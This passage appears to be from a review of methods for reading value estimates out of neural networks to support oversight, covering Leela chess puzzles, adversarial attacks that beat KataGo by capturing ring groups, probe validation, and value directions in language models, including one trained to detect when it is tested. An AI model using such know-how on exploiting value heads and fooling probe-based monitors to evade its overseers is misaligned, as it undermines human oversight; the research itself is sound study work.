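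On 166,500 new ladders, the extra output was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for ResTNet. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the usual 50% baseline for guessing does not apply. Both networks were trained on the same games, so the difference came from their design. An overseer therefore can't assume that a network has learned something just because its training data contained the evidence.

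### Winning moves that Leela drops

A network's value head may give a low estimate for a position even when the network has found a winning move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports many such positions from a study of how Leela solves chess puzzles. The researchers determined which move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers by passing that layer's activations to the policy head with the contributions of all later layers switched off.

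In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, all hard for a weaker network. They kept only those in which Leela, after the first winning move, gave every later one a probability above 50%. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead.

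In its middle layers, the network had done more than guess the winning moves. A probe could recover the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Interfering with the activations for that move's destination square also made the correct first move less likely.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a preference for safe play, which usually serves Leela well, overrides the solution in the last layers. To test this, they changed the activations at a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

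The value head gave these average estimates for the player to move:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. But at the puzzle position itself, it rated a loss as more likely than a win.

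### Why looking one move ahead helps

These estimates are consistent because a position's value is the average of the values after each possible move, weighted by how likely the player is to choose that move. Across the forgotten puzzles, the policy head gave the correct move an average probability of 16.9%. With a 75.7% chance of winning afterwards, this move contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves contribute 10.2 points, for a total of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%.

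The direct estimate is therefore roughly right for a player who usually misses the win. It is too low for Leela with search, although the value head was trained on games that Leela played with search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. They think these positions probably never came up in training.

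An overseer can learn more by evaluating the position after each possible move. When a win depends on a sacrifice, the network no longer has to find that move once the player has made it, and the rest of the win is usually clearer. The overseer can also look at the best move separately, whereas an estimate for the original position averages it with moves that give up the win.

In one of the puzzles, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate on the next move. The value head gave an 8.3% chance of winning before the sacrifice, 99.3% after it, and at most 0.2% after any other move. The policy head gave the sacrifice a probability of 36.0%, just below the 36.1% for a pawn move. Averaging the values after each move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, gives about a 36% chance of winning. The direct estimate of 8.3% was therefore much too low even for a player who chose moves with those probabilities.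 Over thousands of puzzles, the direct estimate and the weighted average agree well on average, but not in every position.

The number an overseer should use depends on what they want to know. The 99.3% shows that a win is available, but if Leela plays its preferred pawn move, its chance of winning is 0.2%. An overseer could also treat a large gap between the best available value and the value of the chosen move as a warning.

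The difference would probably be smaller in ordinary positions, because these puzzles have a single clearly best move and Sandmann and colleagues selected the ones Leela gets wrong. Taking the highest of many estimates also tends to overstate the value, as in offline learning. Outside games, an overseer may not be able to list the possible actions or predict their results.

### An attack on KataGo's value head

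Looking one move ahead helps only if the value head's estimate for the next position is accurate. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human player, and its value head learned from self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

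The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value head typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the capture. The adversary's value head gives less confident estimates that change more gradually.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not solve the problem:

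| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer. The search evaluates most future positions with the same value head, so it keeps getting the same mistaken estimates unless it reaches the capture.

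Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. KataGo's weakness was hard to predict from its skill in ordinary games. Players had used the program widely since 2019, as an opponent and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

A second program may not provide an independent check either. The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against those programs. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero and to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

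### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing a ring.

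Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Search per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from known attacks (December 2023 version) | 512 visits | 91% |
| Positions from known attacks (May 2024 version) | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 visits | 81% |
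| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer in place of the convolutional network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games exploited a different weakness, which training on known attacks had left open. Instead of using a ring, it got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules against repetition stopped KataGo from capturing a stone in return.

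For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. KataGo learned to beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended KataGo, still won 81% of games against it when KataGo used 512 visits. The same adversary won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. The adversaries from all nine rounds captured rings. These rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but the differences matter little to a human player.

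The third defence addressed the theory that convolutional networks misjudge rings because they process the board locally. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer network, but it was also vulnerable, so convolution cannot be the only cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents that choose moves the same way may never explore positions with rings.

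Ju and colleagues had more success with ResTNet, which combines both designs. They had the convolutional network and ResTNet each play the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and ResTNet lost 23.91%. The other defences failed against new adversaries trained to beat them, but Ju and colleagues did not test ResTNet this way.

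They also trained both networks to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. In games with rings, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 for every point, which favours neither player, would give an error of about 1, so even ResTNet's predictions were no more accurate on average than that.

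## Training a readout and testing what it measures

A network trained only to predict behaviour has no value head, so an overseer who wants an estimate of value has to fit a readout to its activations. Fitting one is easy, but checking whether it measures value is harder, because a readout can do well on test data by tracking something else.

### Fitting a linear probe

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, fitted probes to a robot controller trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. The controller takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They ran 300 successful recordings through the frozen network and saved each layer's activations at every time step. A layer produces a list of numbers for each piece of its input, so they averaged these into one list per time step.

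The target for each time step t was the fraction of the run remaining, 1 − t/T, where T is the length of the run. They used linear regression to find the weights w and the constant b that minimized the average squared error between w · h + b and the targets. They held back 20% of the recordings for validation and tested the probe on 600 new runs, half of them failures.

This target needs no human labels, but it is not the same as value, because a robot that has nearly finished pouring a drink may still be about to drop the glass. The probe can reveal a failure only indirectly, when its estimate of the remaining work stays too high for the time that has passed.

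The best layer to read depends on the quantity being read. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) fitted probes to every layer of an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Patterns that could win the game at once were easiest to read in the last layers, and patterns that would matter only later in the middle layers. Value depends on both kinds of pattern, so an overseer has to try several layers.

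Reporting the best score among many layers overstates accuracy, because one layer may score well by luck. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, avoided this by fitting probes on 60% of the games, choosing the layer on another 20%, and scoring the chosen probe once on the rest. All positions from one game have to go into the same group because they share a result. Otherwise, a probe could predict the result of a test position by matching it to training positions from the same game.

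### Choosing a target

The simplest target for a value probe is the return the agent went on to collect. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* calls averaging such returns Monte Carlo value estimation, and notes that returns are noisy, especially further into the future.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning reduces the noise by using the estimate for the next situation as part of the target. Suppose a position appears in only one recorded game, which the player lost, and the position after it appears in 100 games, of which the player won 60. Fitting to returns pulls the estimate for the first position towards 0, while TD learning pulls it towards 0.60. But if the estimate for the second position is wrong, TD learning pulls the estimate for the first towards that wrong value.

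Dumas and colleagues, whose label-free search in Pong found the ball's position instead of value, also published notes by Robert Klassert on other targets. One suggestion is to minimise the squared TD error directly:

(v(s) − r − γv(s'))².

Adjusting successive estimates together to minimize the squared differences between them can give the wrong values when chance affects what happens next. Suppose a position leads with equal probability to a second position, where a win is certain, or a third, where a loss is certain. The true values of the three positions are 0.5, 1 and 0, and the squared errors add up to 0.25 per game, all from the jump at the first step. Estimates of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 spread the jump over two steps and halve the total to 0.125, so the fit would move toward them. Standard TD learning avoids the problem by holding the later estimate fixed while it adjusts the earlier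 one.

Klassert's notes also propose a constraint that needs no rewards. An experimenter makes noisy copies of a near-optimal policy, fits a separate value probe for each copy, and requires the original policy to have a higher value than the copies in every situation. True values would meet this condition, because random mistakes make a near-optimal policy worse.

Probes for almost anything else would also meet this constraint. If the copies differ from the original only in sometimes acting at random, their networks have the same activations as the original's in any given situation. A probe for the side the ball is on would then pass, as long as the copies' probes used the same weights with a lower constant b. The notes propose combining the constraint with other terms, but finding value would then depend mostly on those terms.

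One commenter on the Pong study felt that using the true reward for the labels was "cheating". The objection is fair if the aim is to discover what an unfamiliar agent wants, because making the labels would require already knowing the answer. The commenter suggested studying how a feature affects behaviour instead, but added that behaviour also depends on what the agent believes will happen.

The objection is weaker if the overseer already knows what counts as success, as in chess, and only wants to estimate it earlier. But success labels exist only for cases that people can check, so the readout is useful only if it stays accurate on cases they can't check.

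Dumas and colleagues also tried labels from the agent's own value head. With these labels they could find value in the separate network that chose the moves, though they did not measure how accurately. The value head gave mostly even estimates until the ball had passed a player, so the labels carried little information about most of the game. The commenter who objected to true rewards also suggested a good test for any such probe, which is to construct scenes in which the paddle misses the ball by larger and larger margins and check whether the reading falls.

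### Whose side the network takes

A linear probe can fail even when the network represents the right information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes an example in Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next move from lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs flip to the player's colour, so knowing who placed a disc isn't enough to determine who owns it now.

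The network's makers had fitted probes for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and nonlinear ones did well, so they concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
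| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

The same thing could happen with value. A network that predicts the next move has good reason to represent how well the player to move is doing. Suppose it holds this quantity as +1 when that player is ahead and −1 when behind, and an overseer fits a probe for White's chances:

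| | White to move | Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| White is ahead | +1 | −1 |
| White is behind | −1 | +1 |

The network's number is positive half the time and negative half the time whether White is ahead or behind, so its correlation with White's chances is zero. Adding whose turn it is as a second input to the probe does not help, because White's chances depend on the product of the two numbers and a linear probe can only add them. The overseer would find no signal, even though the network tracks the score perfectly.

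In a two-player game, labeling each position from the point of view of the player to move fixes this problem. In a negotiation or an email thread with several people, the overseer may not know whose point of view the network's value estimate reflects, or whether it reflects the same one throughout. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no estimate of value.

### What the input already reveals

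A successful probe can be misleading too, because it may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identified parts of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

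| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was hardly better at the real task but could memorise nearly all the random labels, so its high score is much weaker evidence about the network.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe memorises each word's label. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a baseline for probe accuracy.

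The random labels should be predictable from whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve the task when inserted elsewhere. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this shuffled control. A value probe needs a similar check if, for example, long games end in draws more often than short ones.

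In Hex, Lovering and colleagues rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and fitted new probes to the network's activations on the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex positions. If a probe does much better on the real boards, the network's processing must make the pattern easier for the probe to detect.

Garg's method compares a probe with two reference scores. The floor is the best score that a predictor can get from simple features of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The probe's share of the gap between them is

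U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello-GPT, Garg's floor used who had placed a disc on each square and when, but ignored all the flips. The ceiling is 1, because the list of moves determines the board. With linear predictors throughout, the results were:

| Labels | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.803 | 0.986 | 0.93 |
| Black, white, empty | 0.762 | 0.745 | −0.07 |

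In the first row, the probe gains 0.986 − 0.803 = 0.183 out of a possible 0.197, or 93%. In the second, it does slightly worse than a predictor that doesn't use the network at all. An accuracy of 0.745 would have seemed respectable compared with the 0.46 that Garg gives for chance.

The result depends on the choice of floor. When Garg allowed nonlinear predictors for the floor, U for the black and white labels fell to −0.30, while U for the other labels hardly changed, at 0.92. The same black and white probe had a U of +0.33 when the floor used only the move number and the square's location. An overseer should therefore choose the floor before seeing the probe's score.

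Garg also rechecked published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier that only counted short sequences of words and letters in the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written these conversations to reveal the attributes, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the chatbot has a model of its users, though it may still have one. A readout of approval fitted to conversations full of praise and complaint would have the same problem.

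For a chess value probe, the obvious floor is the piece count. Suppose the piece count explains 20% of the variation in results, the best possible predictor explains 40%, and the probe explains 35%. Then U is (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.75. If the overseer ignored the unpredictability of human games and used a ceiling of 1, U would be only 0.19. The true ceiling for human games is unknown. An overseer could estimate it by training a strong network directly on results, but too low an estimate would make the probe look better than it is.

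### When accuracy falls on unfamiliar cases

A probe that passes these tests on familiar data may do worse on unfamiliar data. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the starting back rank so that players can't rely on memorised openings. They probed the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

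The probes identified six strategic ideas, such as a knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 40 Chess960 positions for each idea. These are the accuracies of the best of three kinds of probe:

| Idea | Standard chess | Chess960, same probe | Chess960, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
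| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

The paper's summary gives a drop of 10–20%, but the drops in its full results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three kinds of probe. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network's fall from grandmaster strength to closer to amateur level in Chess960 supports this conclusion.

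The probe scores alone can't show whether the network represents the ideas less clearly in Chess960. If it represented them just as clearly but in a different direction, new probes should have recovered the lost accuracy. They did not, but they were trained on very few positions. The ideas may also be harder to recognise in Chess960, even for a perfect observer.

Garg demonstrated the second possibility in a setting where the ceiling was known exactly. Small networks learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires working out how much the studies really differ and how much of their disagreement is noise. Garg then tested them on noisier studies and probed for the total precision of the evidence:

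| | Familiar data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the largest network still represented about four fifths of what could be inferred from the data. Its answers got worse, though. On familiar data, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal method that knew how much the studies differed, and on the noisier data it was about twice as large. So a stable U does not guarantee that the network uses the information well.

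The ceiling on how well a value readout can predict outcomes will often fall. The result of a chess game is harder to predict on move 5 than on move 40, and the outcome of a year-long project is harder to predict in its first week than later on. If the ceiling has fallen, fitting a better probe won't help much, and the overseer has to wait for more evidence. If U has fallen, labels from the new setting might help. In both cases the overseer should rely on the reading less.

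### Finding the wrong feature without labels

Where labels run out, an overseer might search for value by its logical properties, as Dumas and colleagues did. They adapted a method for finding truth in language models, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a set of yes–no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe followed by a squashing function turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true, p₊ or p₋. Training minimises

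(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before fitting, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each one, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

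The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. An overseer would want a readout of what a model knows to stay accurate like this when the model's answers get worse.

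The loss does not determine which end of the scale means true, because swapping the ends leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever orientation gave the better score. If the readout were for value instead, the overseer would not know whether a high reading meant winning or losing, though a few labelled cases would settle it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. A readout can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, by tracking any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "q". It sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 if the question has the property, and does the reverse otherwise. The loss is then zero because the two values always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0.

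The proof does not establish which property a probe will find in practice, so the paper also reports experiments. In one, a language model was given film reviews, and the probe was meant to identify whether each review was positive. The word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly.

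A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes followed Alice's opinion instead of the review. In another experiment, the prompt only explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. In almost half of the runs, the probe gave Alice's answer for companies but still did well on other topics. Removing the most prominent irrelevant feature may not be enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature might not be knowledge either.

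Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with better methods. A language model has to represent what many different people believe, and any coherent set of beliefs has the logical properties of knowledge. Similarly, a model of the hospital's emails may represent how well the purchasing manager, the auditor and the hospital each think things are going. All three estimates would behave like values, so the overseer could not use logical constraints to determine which one the probe had found.

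Labels help only if they rule out other quantities that the readout could be measuring. Garg reviewed published truth probes that had been trained on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the probe for one model was right only 7% of the time. It had apparently learned whether the first number was larger. Probes trained on both kinds of statement were right 97% of the time on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier based on wording alone did no better than guessing. An overseer should therefore label cases in which value differs from its likely substitutes, such as games that a player is winning with fewer pieces.

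### Information the network does not use

Even a probe that finds the right quantity may be reading information that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to predict chess moves and fitted probes to each network to read out the board state. They then had programs play legal moves against the networks to try to elicit illegal replies. If a network relied on the board state that the probe reads, moves that make the probe misread the board should also cause illegal replies.

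For a network trained on 10 million random games, the attacks succeeded this often:

| How the attacker chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| To make the probe's board as wrong as possible | 54.1% |

Choosing moves to confuse the probe was less effective at making the networks play illegal moves than choosing moves at random. When this attack did succeed against a network trained on human games, only 19% of the illegal replies would have been legal on the board the probe read out. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move, but the network played it anyway. Training networks to predict both the board and the moves made almost no difference to how often they played illegal moves.

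These results seem to conflict with interventions that changed a network's moves by editing its internal representation of the board. Karvonen did this in chess, and Nanda and colleagues did it in Othello. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations for a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions of legal moves on the altered board averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

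The difference may come from which layers were studied. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move and the board information may be left over from earlier steps. Nanda and colleagues changed activations in several layers. They also found that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before it has computed the complete board, so it seems to have more than one way of choosing a move.

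How accurately a probe reads a quantity is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. They fitted probes for parts of its plan, then changed the activations to alter each part and checked whether the network acted accordingly:

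| What the probe reads | Probe accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box to be pushed | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a value attached to each competing plan but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose between plans by comparing their values. If so, it has no such values for an overseer to read, even though it plans well.

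A failed intervention is hard to interpret. In the Sokoban study, weak changes had no effect and strong ones made the network act at random. The researchers also changed the activations for only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the old plan. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information in that direction, but not what that information is. If pushing a chess network towards "winning" makes it predict more exchanges, the direction could still represent a lead in pieces rather than the chance of winning.

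Claiming that a readout shows what an agent wants requires evidence that the quantity it measures affects what the agent does. An overseer who only wants a forecast can use any information that predicts the outcome, even if the agent doesn't use it. But training puts no pressure on a network to keep unused information accurate, so further training could make the forecast worse without visibly changing the agent's behaviour.

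### Nonlinear readouts

A nonlinear probe can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot, so it can find information that a linear probe misses. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe recovered whether each disc was black or white because it could combine "mine" and "yours" with whose turn it was. An overseer who hadn't thought to relabel the discs as "mine" and "yours" would have needed a nonlinear probe to read the board.

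The same flexibility lets a probe learn to predict values itself instead of reading them from the network. Given the location of every piece and the results of enough games, a large nonlinear probe could learn to evaluate chess positions, as AlphaGo's value network learned to evaluate Go positions. Its estimates might be accurate, but they would come from the labels. The overseer would then have no reason to expect the probe to be accurate on cases people can't already judge, and those cases are the reason for reading out a predictor's values.

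More flexible probes can score lower than simpler ones. In the Chess960 study, the neural probe that read all the activations in a layer did worse than both linear methods on every idea, even in standard chess, perhaps because it had too few examples.

An overseer can apply Garg's floor by training the same nonlinear probe twice, once on the network's activations and once on a plain description of the position, and comparing the scores. In Garg's test on Othello-GPT's black and white discs, the nonlinear probe scored 0.89 on the activations, and a nonlinear predictor given only who had placed each disc scored 0.80. The network had therefore contributed a little under half of the possible improvement over 0.80, although the probe's accuracy looked high on its own.

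## Value estimates inside language models

Researchers have fitted many readouts to language models to predict whether the model's own answer will be right. Maths answers are easy to check, so success labels are plentiful, as they are in chess. But overseers who want to use a predictor need an estimate of how things are going for the people whose words it predicts, and much less research addresses that.

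### Earlier work on self-knowledge

Anthropic proposed adding a value head to a language model to predict whether the model could answer a question correctly. A simpler method is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct. Other researchers then showed that a linear probe can predict from the question alone whether the model's answer will be right. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that activations partway through a chain of reasoning reveal whether it will reach the correct answer.

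These readouts all concern answers to questions. Jiang and colleagues looked for a signal that a model is on the right track, whatever its task.

### A value axis from a guessing game

In the game, a player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1. To control when the player discovered the rule, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these games, using 50 rules. They ran the games through Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded its activations.

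The researchers computed the axis from the first paragraph after the discovery. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, the dash satisfies the rule, so they subtracted the average activations on the words before the dash from the average on the words after it. They then averaged these differences over all the games. The value reading for a passage is the average cosine similarity between its activations and this axis. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the two point the same way.

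On 25 new rules, the readings separated words after the rule was met from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. However, the words after the rule is met always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also do well on new rules. The direction may also partly reflect having met a goal rather than expected success, because a player who already knows the rule should expect +1 before writing the dash. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may include features specific to the guessing game.

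Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Readings taken just before the reply separated the problems on which it usually said yes from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. When the researchers supplied the reply themselves, the reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the reading was higher on "no", so the axis does not just respond to agreement. But these tests compare the readings with the model's stated confidence, not with whether its answers were right.

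The readings also fell sharply just before the model backtracked with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually". Solutions with backtracking had lower readings on average than those without it, even at the same length.

Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions to 225 coding problems and compared them with four kinds of altered version. The readings distinguished the originals best from versions with shuffled lines, next best from versions whose variable names had been replaced with single characters, and less well from versions with logical bugs or syntax errors. Renaming variables makes a program harder to read but doesn't stop it from working, so the axis seems to respond to how code looks as well as to whether it works.

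### Steering and preference training

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Jiang and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations while the model worked. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed, less likely to backtrack, and inclined to write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. The axis therefore influences how confidently the model acts, but these results do not show that readings along it accurately estimate the model's chances of success.

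In another experiment, they trained 50 copies of the model to pick a favourite word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then placed each word from the list in the model's answer and checked which one had the highest reading:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
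| Model chooses the favourite word | 27% | 88% |
| Favourite word has the highest reading | 21% | 36.2% |

The training raised the favourite word's reading on the value axis, even though it did not use the axis. But the trained models nearly always chose that word, while it had the highest reading in only about a third of trials. An overseer who used the axis to identify a model's favourite word would usually have picked the wrong one.

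The readings for favourite words in the user's prompt hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the "boundary" axis, by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule with the next paragraph, written after the first +1. The favourite word's reading on this axis rose in both the prompt and the answer. Steering the word in the prompt along the boundary axis, but not along the value axis, raised the share of trials in which the untrained model chose it, from 37.7% to 44.1%.

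They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is in general, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. If so, one network has separate directions for its chance of success and for the user's approval, two of the quantities an overseer must distinguish. The evidence comes from only ten favourite words. A stronger test would use successful work that the user dislikes and failed work that the user likes.

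Preference training also affected unrelated tasks. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the trained models to name functions and variables using the word they had been trained to prefer, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Other words had little effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when asked to use it. Variable names don't affect whether a program works, so training can make a model act more confidently without improving its chances of success.

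Later training can also change what produces a high reading. Among real chat prompts, Qwen3-8B had some of its lowest readings for questions such as "is Taiwan China?" and some of its highest for requests to extract figures from a text. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, did not show this pattern. The researchers also built a value axis for a larger model that others had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company as a sign that it was being tested. Mentioning the company raised the readings in the trained model but not in the original. An overseer would need to recheck a readout after each round of training.

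### Value neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, trains a small nonlinear probe on one layer to predict whether the model's own attempts will succeed. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial answer is the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there. Training minimises the squared TD errors between successive tokens, with the final reward as the target for the last estimate.

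Xu and colleagues used these TD errors partly to keep the probe from relying on fixed features of the question. But their main test reads the estimate before the model has written anything, when the question is all there is to go on. These are the average AUROCs for predicting whether the answer will be right, across four models:

| Predictor | MATH500 (maths) | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
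| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe on all activations | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |

On the maths problems, the value neurons did only slightly better than question length. The comparison also favours the neurons, because their scores are for whichever number of neurons gave the best result. Readings taken at the end of the answer were more accurate, with AUROCs mostly above 0.8 on another set of maths problems.

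Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one number in a layer's list of activations. To find the value neurons, they ranked neurons by the total size of the weights the probe gave them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC stayed about the same even when less than 1% remained.

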